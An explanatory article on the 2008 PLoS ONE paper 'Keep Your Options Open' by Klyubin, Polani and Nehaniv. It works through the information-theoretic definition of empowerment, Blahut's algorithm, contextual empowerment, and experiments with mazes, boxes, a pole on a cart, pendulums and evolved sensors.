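# "Keep Your Options Open": the 2008 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv on empowerment

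## What the paper proposed and how it defined empowerment

Empowerment measures how much an agent can change what it will later perceive. In this literature, an agent is anything that senses and acts, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated creature. The unit is the bit. An agent whose actions don't affect what it senses has 0 bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about either of two perceptibly different results has 1 bit. The measure draws on the everyday idea that when it is unclear what one will want later, it seems sensible to stay where many things remain possible.

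*Keep Your Options Open* proposed empowerment as a candidate principle behind the evolution and development of the link between an organism's senses and its movements. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv worked at the University of Hertfordshire in England, Klyubin on a doctoral studentship, and published the paper in PLoS ONE on 24 December 2008. They had introduced the simplest form of the measure at a conference in 2005, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, and tested it in mazes. The 2008 paper added a version that takes account of what the agent knows about its situation, along with new experiments, including one with a pole balanced on a cart.

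### Guidance before drives exist

Selection by survival gives an organism sparse and late feedback. An animal killed by a single wrong action can't learn from it. Populations adapt because offspring inherit what worked for the survivors, but populations are finite and often very small compared with the number of possible behaviours, so only a small fraction of those behaviours is ever tried. In *Empowerment*, a second conference paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wrote, "Evolutionary feedback via death seems to be hardly sufficient."

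Specific drives fill part of the gap. Hunger, for example, signals a problem long before an animal starves. But hunger had to evolve first, as did the regulation of body temperature and blood sugar. The mechanism for holding a variable steady is general, but which variables are held steady had to evolve separately in different lineages. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that a general measure of how good a situation is might guide behaviour where no such drive exists yet, and that over many generations its guidance could "crystallize" into specialised drives.

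Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv start from quantities that already roughly indicate how well an agent is doing. For a bacterium that feeds on sugar, this is the sugar concentration around it; for a chimpanzee, it is rank in the group; and for a person, it might be money in the bank. Each is a proxy for the agent's options. More sugar means a longer life and more chances to reach promising places, higher rank means more choice of mates, and more money means more things one can do. The board game Othello offers a purer example in mobility, the number of moves open to a player in a given position. Increasing one's mobility is a powerful rule of thumb, even for a player who cannot foresee the outcome.

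Klyubin and colleagues want a measure that generalises mobility and is both local and universal. They call a measure local if it covers only a limited number of steps ahead of the present state, so that it can give feedback sooner than the agent's survival or death would. They call it universal if it has the same definition for every agent and task, and if it matters to a wide range of species and habitats. A formula can meet the first of these two conditions by itself, but the second is a claim about the world and is much harder to establish.

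### From counting moves to measuring information

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues rejected counting an agent's available actions as a measure of empowerment, because different actions can have the same result and the same action can have different results on different occasions. Counting results would be better, but someone would have to decide when two results differ. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the open page matters, but not if what the reader feels and sees on the way also counts. If a neurosurgeon observes that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but the patient never perceives any consequence of that, directly or indirectly, does the patient have control over the neuron?

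Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv count an agent's control only if the agent can perceive it through its own sensors, even if it is obvious to an outside observer. They followed the psychologist James Gibson, who held that animals view their surroundings in terms of what they can perceive and do there.

The setting is the perception-action loop, which runs in discrete time steps. At step t, the world is in state Rₜ, and the agent's sensor has a reading Sₜ that depends on that state. The agent then performs an action Aₜ, and the next state of the world, Rₜ₊₁, depends on both the old state and the action. The new state produces the next sensor reading, and the loop repeats. All of these are random variables, since both the world and the sensor may be noisy.

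"Keep Your Options Open" treats the part of the perception-action loop that runs from actions, through the world, to later sensor readings as a communication channel of the kind Claude Shannon studied in the 1940s. In such a channel, a sender transmits a signal X and a receiver gets a signal Y, which may be garbled. The channel is the table of probabilities p(y|x) of receiving each signal y when x was sent. In empowerment, the agent is both sender and receiver, sending with its muscles or motors and receiving with its senses.

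Two quantities from Shannon's theory do the rest. The first is mutual information, which states how much, in bits, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Write H(Y) for the uncertainty about Y (a fair coin has 1 bit of it, a coin with two heads has none) and H(Y|X) for the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Then

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = Σ p(x) p(y|x) log₂ ( p(y|x) / p(y) ),

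where the sum runs over all pairs of signals. This number depends on the channel and also on the sender's habits. Over a perfect telephone line, a caller who always says the same word transmits 0 bits.

The second quantity, channel capacity, removes the dependence on habits. It is the largest mutual information that any way of choosing the input can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y).

Capacity belongs to the channel alone.

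### The definition

Let the agent perform n actions in a row, starting at step t, and then read its sensor. The number n is the horizon. Klyubin and colleagues define n-step empowerment as the capacity of the channel from the whole action sequence to that one final reading:

E = max over p(aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₙ₋₁) of I(Aₜ, …, Aₜ₊ₙ₋₁; Sₜ₊ₙ).

The maximum is taken over joint distributions, so the actions within a sequence may depend on each other. With k possible actions per step there are kⁿ sequences, so empowerment cannot exceed n log₂ k bits. It is also limited by what the sensor can register, so an agent whose sensor has only four possible readings has at most 2 bits of empowerment. Capdepuy (2010), in the Hertfordshire doctoral thesis *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, proved the general result that empowerment is at most the smaller of the channel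 capacity from actions to the world and the capacity from the world to the sensor. It can fall below both, for example when the agent can move some things but see only others.

Because empowerment is a maximum, it measures what the agent could do, not what it does. Klyubin and colleagues describe the calculation as removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains, meaning the body and its connection to the surroundings. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car with a full tank, which has higher empowerment than one with an empty tank because it can realise more outcomes. This is true even if the full car stays parked all year. For the same reason, an agent that seeks empowerment doesn't need to follow the distribution that attains the maximum, which would mean trying out options at random in the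 most informative proportions. It uses the value to compare the states it might move to.

The definition must also distinguish causation from correlation. There can be mutual information between an agent's observed actions and its later sensations even if the actions don't cause the sensations. A person who takes an umbrella when the sky is dark will often feel rain soon afterwards, but the umbrella does not bring the rain. Observation can also hide real influence. Capdepuy explains this with a small network from earlier work by Nihat Ay and Polani, which works like a lamp that lights only when its two switches are in different positions. A coin toss sets both switches the same way. The switches then share 1 bit although neither affects the other, and the lamp never lights, so it seems unconnected to anything. But if someone sets one switch independently, the coin controls the lamp completely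 and a full bit flows from one to the other.

Klyubin and colleagues treat actions as interventions. They disconnect the choice of action from the sensors and drive it from a source of randomness that is independent of everything else in the system. Any correlation between that source and a later sensor reading must then have come through the actions. Following Klyubin's thesis, Capdepuy compares the method to a radioactive tracer injected at one point in the bloodstream to see where it goes. One can obtain the probabilities p(s|a) by trying random actions or by calculating them from a full model of the world. Passive observation is sometimes enough, for instance in a simulation where the whole state is visible at every step.

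The measure is open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes its entire action sequence in advance and carries it out without correcting for what it senses on the way. This can understate control. Suppose a coin lands in front of an agent, which may then turn it over or leave it. If the agent must decide before the coin lands, the face that finally shows is random whatever it decides, so its empowerment over that face is 0 bits. If it may look first, it can choose heads or tails, and its empowerment is 1 bit. Klyubin and colleagues knew that the definition could include feedback but noted that this makes the computation more complicated. Two years later, Capdepuy worked out a closed-loop version using directed information, a relative of mutual information that counts only influence running forward in time.

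Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) extend this in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They use a closed-loop form, in which the agent can react to what it observes, and include every state along the way as well as the last one. The result is never smaller than the original measure, because a sequence of actions fixed in advance is still one of the agent's possible strategies and the final state is part of the path. Turning a page with the left hand and turning it with the right count as two outcomes under this form if the state records the hand, but as one under the 2008 formula if the sensor shows only the open page. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field's first eight years, guessed that feedback would make little difference in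 most scenarios and would take far more computation.

### Small cases

In a world without noise the formula becomes very simple. Each action sequence a leads to exactly one sensor reading, so once the sequence is known no uncertainty about the reading remains, and H(S|A) = 0. Mutual information is then just H(S), the uncertainty about the reading before anyone knows the sequence. Suppose K different readings are within reach. Uncertainty over K possibilities is greatest when all are equally likely, and the agent can arrange that: it picks one sequence for each reading and gives each of these the probability 1/K. The uncertainty is then log₂ K, so

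E = log₂ K.

Empowerment in a deterministic world is the logarithm of the number of outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. It differs from mobility in Othello, which counts moves rather than their distinguishable consequences. Since the logarithm rises with the number of outcomes, the state with the highest empowerment is the one with the most such outcomes, whether or not they are good.

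Noise is where a plain count stops working. The table gives four cases, each with the actions chosen in the best proportions.

| Situation | Uncertainty about the reading (bits) | Uncertainty left once the action is known (bits) | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundred actions, one perceived result | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two actions, two reliable results | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Two actions, results confused 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
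| Two actions, then a reading that is pure noise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first two cases, from Klyubin and colleagues' 2005 paper, show why the number of actions is a poor guide to empowerment. If the hundred actions had split into two groups, each reliably producing a different result, empowerment would have been 1 bit, the same as for the agent with two actions.

In the third row, both actions are equally likely, so both readings are too, and H(S) = 1 bit. Given the action, the reading is right with probability 0.9 and wrong with probability 0.1, which leaves an uncertainty of −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. The difference is 0.53 bits. An error one time in ten thus removes almost half of the agent's control, because the agent cannot tell which tenth of the readings is wrong. In the last row, where the error rate is one half, the readings vary as much as before, but the agent's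 actions have no effect on them. Variation in the readings adds to empowerment only when the agent's actions cause it.

### Blahut's algorithm

In the noisy cases above, the best distribution over actions follows from symmetry. Usually, one has to search for it. Klyubin and colleagues use an iterative method that Richard Blahut published in 1972, the same year Suguru Arimoto found it independently. Salge and colleagues describe the steps.

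1. Give every action sequence the same probability. Any other starting point will do as long as no probability is zero, because the method only ever multiplies probabilities, and a zero would stay zero.
2. Work out the average distribution of readings, p(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a), under the current probabilities.
3. For each sequence a, compute how far its own distribution of readings departs from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ ( p(s|a) / p(s) ). A sequence with distinctive consequences scores high. One whose consequences look like the average scores zero.
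4. Multiply each sequence's probability by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale so that the probabilities again sum to one.
5. Recompute the scores and take their average, weighted by the new probabilities, as the estimate of empowerment. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate barely changes.

A toy world of Capdepuy's, with three cells in a row, illustrates the definition. The agent can step left, step right or stay, and a wall at each end stops it. After each action, its sensor shows which cell it is in. If the agent does not know where it starts and all three cells are equally likely, stepping left puts it in the left cell with probability 2/3 and in the middle cell with probability 1/3. Stepping right puts it in the right cell with probability 2/3 and in the middle cell with probability 1/3. Staying leaves it in any of the three with equal probability.

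With equal weights on the three actions, the average distribution of readings is 1/3 for each cell. Staying has the same distribution, so it scores 0, while left and right score 2/3 of a bit each. The first reweighting raises the weights of left and right from 0.33 to 0.38 each and cuts staying to 0.24, which increases the estimate from 0.44 to 0.51 bits. Two further rounds bring it to 0.56 and then 0.59, and it settles at 0.67. By then staying has lost practically all its weight, because an agent that cannot tell where it started learns nothing from staying there.

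In their experiments, Klyubin and colleagues ran the algorithm to a precision of 0.0001 bits. Iterating takes little computation when the table p(s|a) is small, but the table needs a row for every action sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon.

### Empowerment in context

The agent in the three cells suffers from not knowing where it is. The 2008 paper's main addition to the theory deals with this. A context C is information about the current situation that is taken as known when empowerment is computed. It may consist of any variables in the loop that the coming actions cannot influence. For each value c that the context can have, one computes empowerment E(c) from the probabilities that hold in that context. Contextual empowerment is the average of these values, weighted by how often each context occurs:

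E(C) = Σ p(c) E(c).

The richest possible context is the complete state of the world, which Klyubin and colleagues call "objective" because an agent rarely has access to that much. A "subjective" context contains only what the agent could know, at most its whole history of actions and sensor readings. Such histories soon become too long to handle, so the researchers propose compressing them into a small machine with a few internal states, an approach they test on the robot dog.

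Knowing the context never lowers empowerment, because an agent can always ignore what it knows. Capdepuy derives this in one line from Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages of convex functions. Suppose an agent that knows the context still uses, in every context, the distribution over actions that would be best without that knowledge. Without context, the agent faces a channel that is the average of the channels in the separate contexts. Mutual information is a convex function of the channel, so for a given distribution over actions, the mutual information through the averaged channel is at most the average of the mutual informations through the separate ones. The agent therefore loses nothing by knowing the context, even with this fixed distribution, and choosing the best distribution for each context can only help.

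The two steps match two advantages an agent gains from knowing its situation. It can better interpret the results of its actions, and it can choose actions that suit the circumstances. In the earlier example of the lamp with two switches, suppose the agent sets one switch and a coin toss sets the other. If the agent can't see the other switch, the lamp is equally likely to light whatever the agent does, and its empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can see it, it controls the lamp completely and its empowerment is 1 bit. The agent has the same options in both cases, and the whole gain comes from being able to interpret the result.

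Both advantages appear in the row of three cells. Without context, the agent had 0.67 bits of empowerment, stepping left half the time and right half the time. If it acts the same way but knows its starting cell, it has 1 bit, because the two steps always lead to different cells. If it also adapts its actions to the cell, it can use staying as a third option in the middle, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, there. It still has 1 bit at either end, so the average across the three cells is 1.19 bits.

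State-specific empowerment is guaranteed to be at least as high as the context-free value only on average, not in every state. Klyubin and colleagues write at one point that it is "never smaller", which a reader could wrongly take to apply to each state. An agent that learns it is locked in a cupboard has learned that its empowerment is close to zero, however high the context-free value is. Klyubin and colleagues rely on this variation when they treat empowerment as a utility, a score an agent uses to decide which states to prefer, because the separate values E(c) can guide an agent only if some are lower than others.

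## Simulated tests: mazes, boxes and a pole on a cart

Empowerment gives every state a score, but only experiments can show whether high-scoring states are good places to be. The earliest experiments, with boxes and mazes, are in the 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. *Keep Your Options Open* cites those results without repeating them, and its own tests begin with a pole balanced on a cart.

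### Boxes and mazes

Klyubin and colleagues put an agent on an infinite square grid. At each step it could move to one of the four neighbouring cells or stay put, and its sensor gave its exact position. The world is deterministic, so the agent's n-step empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells it can reach in n steps, which is 2n² + 2n + 1. For five steps that is 61 cells, or log₂ 61 ≈ 5.93 bits, wherever the agent starts.

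They then added a box that fills one cell, and computed five-step empowerment around it in four versions of the world.

| | Box that cannot move | Box that the agent can push |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

An agent right beside a fixed box can reach only 58 cells instead of the 61 it can reach on an empty grid. It loses the box's own cell and the two farthest cells straight behind the box, which are now too far to reach by going round. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. A pushable box that the agent can sense increases empowerment. The agent can still reach all 61 cells, but it can reach many of them with the box in different places, and each combination counts as a separate outcome, for a maximum of about 220. If the agent can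 push the box but can't sense it, empowerment is the same as on an empty grid.

The formula was the same in all four versions, and nobody had to specify that boxes mattered. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) found a similar pattern with a simulated taxi on a five-by-five grid. Empowerment was generally highest in the middle of the grid and lowest in the corners. It also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was in the taxi, around the destination, because the taxi could pick up or drop off a passenger only at those places.

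Klyubin and colleagues' maze was a 10 by 10 grid with walls between some of the cells. Ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells out of 100. They compared each cell's empowerment with the average length of the shortest paths from it to every other cell, a natural measure of how well placed the cell is. Cells with higher empowerment tended to have shorter average paths. This is reassuring but not very surprising, since a cell with many others within ten steps will usually have a low average distance too.

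In the maze, empowerment separates good cells from bad ones only at intermediate horizons. One-step empowerment reflects only the walls next to a cell. With a horizon long enough to cross the whole maze, the agent could reach all 100 cells from anywhere, so every cell would have the same empowerment, 6.64 bits.

### A pole on a cart

Balancing a pole on a cart is a standard exercise in control theory. The pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a straight, level track, and a controller pushes the cart back and forth to keep the pole up. Normally the designer specifies that goal, but Klyubin and colleagues left it out and asked what an agent would do if it only sought empowerment.

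An upright pole is balanced but unstable, and the further it leans, the harder gravity pulls it over. Pushing the cart in the direction of the lean tips the pole back up, while pushing it the other way makes the pole fall faster. A pole that reaches the horizontal stays there, resting on the cart. In the simulation, the pole was 1 m long and weighed 0.1 kg, and the cart weighed 1 kg.

The agent had two actions, a push of 10 N to the left or right, each lasting 0.06 seconds. The horizon was ten actions, which gave 1,024 possible sequences of 0.6 seconds each. At the end of each sequence, the agent sensed only the angle of the pole, sorted into 101 equal bins of just under 2 degrees. The number of sequences allowed up to 10 bits of empowerment, but the sensor limited it to log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits.

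Small initial differences can grow large in such a system. Klyubin and colleagues therefore represented each state by 625 slightly different starts, using five closely spaced values for each of the cart's position, the cart's speed, the pole's angle and its angular speed. Running every sequence from every start takes 640,000 short simulations per state. The results give the probability of each final angle for each sequence, and Blahut's algorithm calculates empowerment from these probabilities.

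When the cart and pole started at rest, empowerment was highest with the pole upright. It declined, with small irregularities, as the starting lean increased, then dropped abruptly to zero at a cutoff angle. Beyond that angle, the pole hits the cart within ten actions whatever the agent does, so the sensor always gives the same reading. With these masses, a steady 10 N push balances gravity at a lean of about 43 degrees, so the cutoff must be somewhat larger than that.

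When the researchers also varied the pole's angular speed, an upright pole at rest no longer had the highest empowerment. States in which the pole leans to one side but is swinging quickly back towards the vertical and beyond scored 0.07 bit higher, because ten actions from there can produce a slightly larger variety of final angles. The effect persisted when the researchers changed the parameters but disappeared when they replaced the cart with a motor at the base of the pole.

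An experimenter can place the system in one of these off-centre states, but the agent can't get there by itself. A pole that is leaning and swinging back must have leaned even further a moment earlier, and according to Klyubin and colleagues, no strategy using the agent's own pushes leads to the required combination of lean and speed. They compare these states to the "Garden of Eden" states of dynamical systems theory, which have no predecessor. The agent also couldn't stay in one, because the pole swings straight through it.

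To turn empowerment values into behaviour, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv used greedy control. At each step the controller predicts the states that would follow a push to the left and a push to the right, computes the ten-step empowerment of each, and makes the push that leads to the higher value. It looks eleven actions ahead, including the push itself, and has no plan beyond that. This rule balanced the pole close to upright. The controller uses only the pole's angle and angular speed, so it also works when the cart is already moving at a constant speed, but nothing in the rule keeps the cart near its starting point.

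### Was the task really left out?

Klyubin and colleagues say they gave the system no goal and no hint of the task one would expect it to solve. This is true of the formula, which contains no term for keeping the pole upright. But they also note that empowerment is determined only once someone has fixed the sensors, actions, resolution and horizon. In this experiment the researchers chose all four, and their sensor measured exactly the quantity that a pole-balancing controller is supposed to control.

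The paper does not try other sensors, but its equations and parameters are enough to work out what would happen if the sensor reported the cart's position as well as the pole's angle. Suppose the pole has fallen and lies flat. The pushes can't raise it, because a horizontal force does not turn a horizontal pole about its hinge, but they still move the cart. A force of 10 N on a total mass of 1.1 kg gives an acceleration of about 9 m/s², so ten pushes to the right move the cart about 1.6 m right, and ten to the left move it the same distance left. Even a sensor that showed only which side of its starting point the cart was on would give the agent 1 bit of empowerment.

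With the same pushes but a finer sensor, the agent would have much more empowerment than the 0 bits it has in the published experiment. By mixing left and right pushes, it can make the cart end up at many points between the two extremes, no more than a few centimetres apart over most of the range. The 625 perturbed starts spread each end point by only about 3 mm. If the sensor sorted the cart's position into bins 10 cm wide, the agent could reliably reach about 30 of them, giving it 4.9 bits.

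So empowerment is zero for a fallen pole because the sensor leaves out the cart's position. Adding the position would probably not make falling attractive, because an agent with an upright pole can vary the pole's angle as well as the cart's position. But an agent with a fallen pole would then keep some control instead of none. If the sensor reported only the cart's position, the pole would hardly affect empowerment, since a 0.1 kg pole has little effect on the motion of a 1 kg cart. Similarly, when the agent could not sense the pushable box, empowerment gave it no reason to go near the box.

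Shah and Tiomkin (2026), in *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production*, object more generally that measures based on mutual information require a designer to pick the variables, and that this choice biases what the agent seeks. The objection seems strongest for robots, whose builders usually know what they want the machine to do. An animal's sensors come from evolution, so no designer has built a task into them, although what the animal values would still depend on what it senses.

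### Continuous systems and learned models

The 2008 experiment relied on a known model of the physics and on sorting the pole's angle into bins. Jung and colleagues extended the method to states described by real numbers and to agents that have to learn how the world works.

In a deterministic simulation without bins, almost every action sequence ends in a slightly different state, so almost every state gets the maximum empowerment. Jung and colleagues therefore added random noise to the simulated movements. The noise determines how far apart two results must be to count as different. They estimated the resulting probabilities by random sampling and again used greedy control.

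Their first system was a pendulum driven by a motor too weak to lift it directly. The motor supplied at most 5 newton-metres of torque, about half the torque gravity exerts when the pendulum is horizontal, so the agent had to swing it back and forth to build up energy. An agent looking three actions ahead, with five torques to choose from, swung the pendulum up and kept it there. The pendulum followed nearly the same path as it did under an optimal controller explicitly instructed to reach the top quickly.

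The second was a simulated bicycle moving at 10 km/h. The agent could shift the rider's weight or turn the handlebars, and the bicycle counted as fallen once it leaned more than 12 degrees. After a fall, no action had any effect, so empowerment was zero. The agent kept the bicycle up for the full 20 seconds of the test from a wide range of starting leans. In many of the failed runs, no controller could have prevented the fall.

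The hardest test was the acrobot, a two-link figure that hangs from a bar like a gymnast and has a motor only at the hips. With a horizon of five actions, it swung up into a handstand and held it, but here the researchers gave the agent considerable help. Full torque in either direction is enough to swing up but too crude for balancing, so they added a third action, a ready-made controller designed to hold a handstand. The agent still had to swing up on its own, because the controller works only very close to the handstand, but the researchers chose that action knowing where the acrobot was meant to end up.

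Jung and colleagues say they knew no better way than trial and error to match the other parameters (the horizon, the noise and the length of an action) to each system. They looked for the shortest horizon "necessary to achieve the desired effect". Too little noise makes all states look equally good, and too much hides the effects of the agent's actions. This supports the objection about designers' choices, because designers can only tune for an effect they already have in mind.

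In a further experiment, the pendulum agent started without knowing the dynamics. It learned them from experience using Gaussian processes, a statistical method that also estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent raised the score of actions whose results it could not yet predict well. It settled into steady behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that the researchers instructed to reach the top, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely they divided the state space. In the end, RMAX did somewhat better on the cost function it was minimising.

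The difference in speed was not due to empowerment alone. The Gaussian processes could generalise from a few observations because the pendulum moves smoothly, whereas RMAX used a grid and had to visit almost every cell. RMAX also had to find where the reward was. Jung and colleagues explain that they could not give RMAX Gaussian processes too, because the reward is the same everywhere except in a tiny region around the goal, and such a model would soon predict the same reward everywhere.

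### Why unstable states score high

A pendulum's empowerment peaks when it is upright. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues trace this to the sensitivity of the dynamics, meaning how much a small action now changes the state later, in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2024).

They assume that the agent's actions and the noise are both weak. One can then follow the path that the system would take if left alone and treat the effect of each small action as a proportional shift away from that path. The shifts form a matrix of sensitivities, and the channel from actions to later states becomes a linear channel with Gaussian noise, whose capacity has a known formula:

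C = max ½ Σ ln(1 + ρᵢσᵢ), with Σσᵢ = P.

Here P is the total power available for control. Each ρᵢ measures how strongly the system responds to one independent pattern of actions, and σᵢ is the share of the power given to that pattern. The maximum is over all ways of dividing the power. For a given amount of power, empowerment is therefore high where small pushes have large effects. Because the formula uses the natural logarithm, the result is in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

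In their pendulum example, which uses a mass of 1 kg and a length of 1 m, gravity amplifies a small kick to an upright pendulum and counteracts one to a hanging pendulum. Solving the equation of motion for small angles shows that the same kick from the agent's motor moves the upright pendulum about 2.3 times as far as the hanging one in half a second, the time horizon they used.

Tiomkin and colleagues link this to Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast small differences between two paths grow or shrink. Empowerment concerns only differences the agent can create, so they define a version of the exponents restricted to the directions in which the agent can push.

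The approximation also meant that empowerment took much less computation, and greedy control based on it performed well. With a torque limit of 1 newton-metre, a fifth of what Jung and colleagues allowed, the pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds and stayed there. A double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between its links went from hanging down to standing upright. A 1 kg pole on a 10 kg cart did the same with a force of at most 1 N. The pole in the 2008 experiment could not hang below the cart, so it never had to swing up from there.

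This explanation limits what we can conclude from the pole experiment about keeping one's options open. In these systems, an agent seeking empowerment looks for positions where the dynamics are unstable but still respond to control, and engineers happen to like setting those positions as goals. Tiomkin and colleagues themselves note that the method leads an agent only to very specific states, and they doubt that greedy control could handle anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

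Results on harder systems support that doubt. Shah and Tiomkin measured how high each system's tip or head ended up, on a scale from 0 for hanging to 1 for fully upright. Greedy empowerment scored 0.9996 for a pole on a cart but only 0.54 for a double pendulum, 0.34 for a triple pendulum and 0.40 for a humanoid figure hanging by its feet. Their own measure, which rewards instability directly, scored above 0.93 on all four. However, it used a planner that searched through many action sequences, while the empowerment agent chose one action at a time, so the gap is not due to the measure alone. Greedy empowerment had also succeeded on a double pendulum in the 2024 study, but that pendulum had its motor between the links rather than at the base.

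## Evolved sensors and a robot dog

In the maze and cart experiments, the researchers fixed the agent's senses and movements and used empowerment to rank states of the world. Empowerment can also rank bodies if researchers fix the starting state and vary the sensor or the set of moves. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv did this in their second conference paper of 2005 and repeated the sensor experiment in finer steps in 2008. The last experiment in the 2008 paper uses a physical robot, a Sony AIBO dog, to test whether the robot's own record of actions and readings is enough to reveal a change in its surroundings.

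### Evolving a sensor

The agent is on an infinite square grid and has the same five moves as in the box experiment, but the grid now has a signal source at its centre. The signal has strength d⁻² at distance d, and strength 2 at the source. The agent's sensor consists of up to 20 detectors at fixed positions relative to the agent, all within a 21 by 21 square centred on it. The sensor outputs only which detector has the highest reading, choosing at random if there is a tie. Since the signal weakens with distance, this is always the detector nearest the source. A sensor with 20 detectors therefore has 20 possible outputs, which limits empowerment to log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits.

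Klyubin and colleagues scored each sensor by the agent's four-step empowerment from a given starting cell, minus 0.001 for each detector. The penalty is so small that it removes only detectors that add almost nothing. They calculated the exact probability of every output for each of the 625 possible four-move sequences, then applied Blahut's algorithm.

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv searched for good sensors with a simple evolutionary algorithm. It starts from five random layouts. In each generation, the five layouts have five offspring each, and the best five of the parents and offspring survive. A mutation adds or deletes one detector. The maximum number of mutations per offspring rises from one to ten over ten generations and then starts again at one, so the search alternates between small changes and large jumps. The algorithm skips any layout it has already evaluated. The researchers ran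 it at least ten times for each starting cell, for 1,000 generations per run, and kept the best layouts.

The 2005 experiment used six starting cells, given here as cells east and north of the source.

| Starting cell | Empowerment of best sensor (bits) | What the sensor registers | Layout when the search is repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4.322 | Displacement from the source | Varies |
| (10, 0) | 4.322 | Displacement | Varies |
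| (10, 10) | 3.907 | Displacement | Almost the same |
| (20, 0) | 3.248 | Bearing to the source | Almost the same |
| (20, 10) | 2.858 | Bearing | Almost the same |
| (20, 20) | 2.807 | Bearing | Almost the same |

Near the source, the detectors form a cluster, and the one that responds shows roughly where the agent is relative to the source. Farther away, they form an arc roughly centred on the source, and the one that responds shows only the direction of the source. In 2008, Klyubin and colleagues moved the starting cell east one step at a time. Clusters scored highest up to 11 cells from the source, and arcs from 12 cells on. Arcs also appeared in the evolving populations at shorter distances, but scored lower than clusters. The researchers compare the switch to a phase transition and emphasise that nobody designed it into the model.

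### Why clusters give way to arcs

The geometry explains most of these numbers. Four steps can take the agent to 41 cells. If a detector lies exactly on the source when the agent reaches a particular cell, only that detector responds, so the agent can identify the cell with certainty. From the centre, any 20 of the 41 cells can have their own detector. All of the roughly 270 billion possible choices reach the 4.32-bit ceiling, which is why the evolved layouts varied from run to run.

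The 21 by 21 square limits this method because no detector can be more than 10 cells from the agent in either the east-west or north-south direction. When the agent starts 10 cells east of the source, 25 of the 41 cells can still have their own detector, which is enough for all 20. The number falls to 16 at 11 cells, 9 at 12 cells, and zero from 15 cells on. The start at (10, 10) supports this account, since exactly 15 cells qualify there and log₂ 15 is 3.907, the value in the table. Those 15 cells also leave no choice about where the detectors go, which fits the stable layout. This start still produced a cluster, although it is about 14 cells from the source in a straight line, because the square reaches farther at its corners than along its sides.

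Without a detector on the source, the agent has to rely on changes in direction. The detectors on an arc all start about equally far from the source, so a small movement can change which one is nearest. Four steps change the bearing by at most about 11 degrees from (20, 0) and about 6 degrees from (20, 20). The 2.807 bits at (20, 20) equal log₂ 7, as if the agent could produce only seven distinct outputs.

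Maximizing empowerment produced two kinds of sensor that nobody had specified in advance, but the size of the square largely determined where one replaced the other. In a square of 41 by 41 cells, a cluster would reach the 4.32-bit ceiling even 20 cells east of the source, and no arc could do better.

### Evolving the moves instead

In the companion experiment of 2005, Klyubin and colleagues fixed the sensor and evolved the actuator, which is the agent's set of available moves. The sensor had 16 outputs that gave a coarse bearing to the source. The agent could have up to ten moves, each a jump of at most four cells horizontally and four vertically.

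From the three nearer starting cells, the best actuators reached 4 bits, the most that 16 outputs allow, with only four moves. From the three farther cells, they reached only 2.807 bits. The agent could not get past the source to its far side in four jumps, so it could not reach many bearings, and the penalty reduced the set to two or three moves. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from all six cells.

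Repeated runs produced much more varied actuators than sensors, all with the same score. Klyubin and colleagues attribute this to the agent's freedom to choose its actions. An agent can make up for an odd set of moves by combining them well, whereas a sensor must take the signal in whatever form the world provides. Salge and colleagues also conclude that an agent's actions should be a more concentrated source of information than its surroundings, and cite later work in which agents learn by watching what other agents do. Klyubin and colleagues expect less variety among real limbs and muscles, where energy and mechanics impose limits that the simulation left out.

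Some of the contrast may come from how the two experiments were set up. Sensors also varied when they had spare capacity, as at (0, 0) and (10, 0). An actuator with ten moves has 10,000 four-step sequences to produce at most 16 outputs, so it nearly always has spare capacity. Comparing equally constrained sensors and actuators would test the explanation better.

### What evolving for empowerment can show

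Both experiments used empowerment itself as the fitness measure. The results show which bodies have high empowerment and that a simple search can find them. They don't show that empowered sensors help an animal survive, because no agent had to eat, escape or reproduce. The 2005 paper gives an example of how selection for empowerment could differ from selection for survival. Suppose an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes can see. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not flashing is of any use. If the animal couldn't make a flash, the same selection would remove its eyes, provided that eyes take resources to maintain.

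A stronger test would select bodies with an empowerment-like measure and then judge them on something else. Hejna, Abbeel and Pinto did this in *Task-Agnostic Morphology Evolution* (2021), using simulated bodies made of jointed limbs. Each body performed random actions for a short time, and a neural network predicted those actions from the body's final state. A body scored well if it had many possible actions and each left a recognisable result. The researchers chose the best body before training it on tasks such as running, jumping or pushing boxes.

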